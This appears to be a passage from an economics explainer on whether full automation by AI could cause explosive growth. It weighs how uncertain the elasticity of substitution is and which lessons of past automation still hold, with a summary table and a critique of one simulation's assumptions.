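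Estimates of sigma, the elasticity of substitution, are harder to trust when machines vastly outnumber people. If two inputs are equally important, doubling one raises output by 33 percent when sigma is 0.5 and by 40 percent when it is 0.9, a difference that errors in the data could easily hide. Increasing that input a thousandfold instead doubles output when sigma is 0.5 and raises it 17-fold when sigma is 0.9.

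Computers provide the best check over such a wide range. Their price fell enormously as they took over more tasks. The new tasks alone should have raised the share of business income spent on computers, but that share hardly changed. This suggests that falling prices pushed the share down, as they do when sigma is below 1. But this evidence comes from computers that did a limited set of tasks, and AI could do many more.

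### What arguments for an explosion take from the past

| Lesson | Does it need people to be essential? | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays near 2 percent a year | Yes, on the weak-link account | Fails as a guide |
| Automation raises average wages | Yes | Wages could rise or fall |
| Capital and labour are complements | Yes | Fails |
| Ideas get harder to find | No | Survives, but r may change |
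| Adoption takes decades | Partly | Physical and legal delays remain |
| Tasks are complements | No | Survives, but sigma is uncertain |

Whether a lesson of past automation survives full automation depends on the mechanism behind it, so each lesson can be judged separately. Even the arguments for an explosion rely on parts of the record. The estimates of r for chips and software are based on research done by humans, and the forecast that machines will keep improving by about 3.5 percent a year is based on data from American business since 1950. Without this evidence, the models could show that an explosion is possible but not how fast growth would be.

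Both sides can be selective about which lessons they keep. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years bases r on the past record but sets sigma at 1. People in the simulation still do most of the work outside software research, so the evidence for a lower sigma still applies. Sceptics make a similar mistake if they expect firms run entirely by machines to take as long as factories did to adopt electricity, since much of that delay came from reorganising human work.
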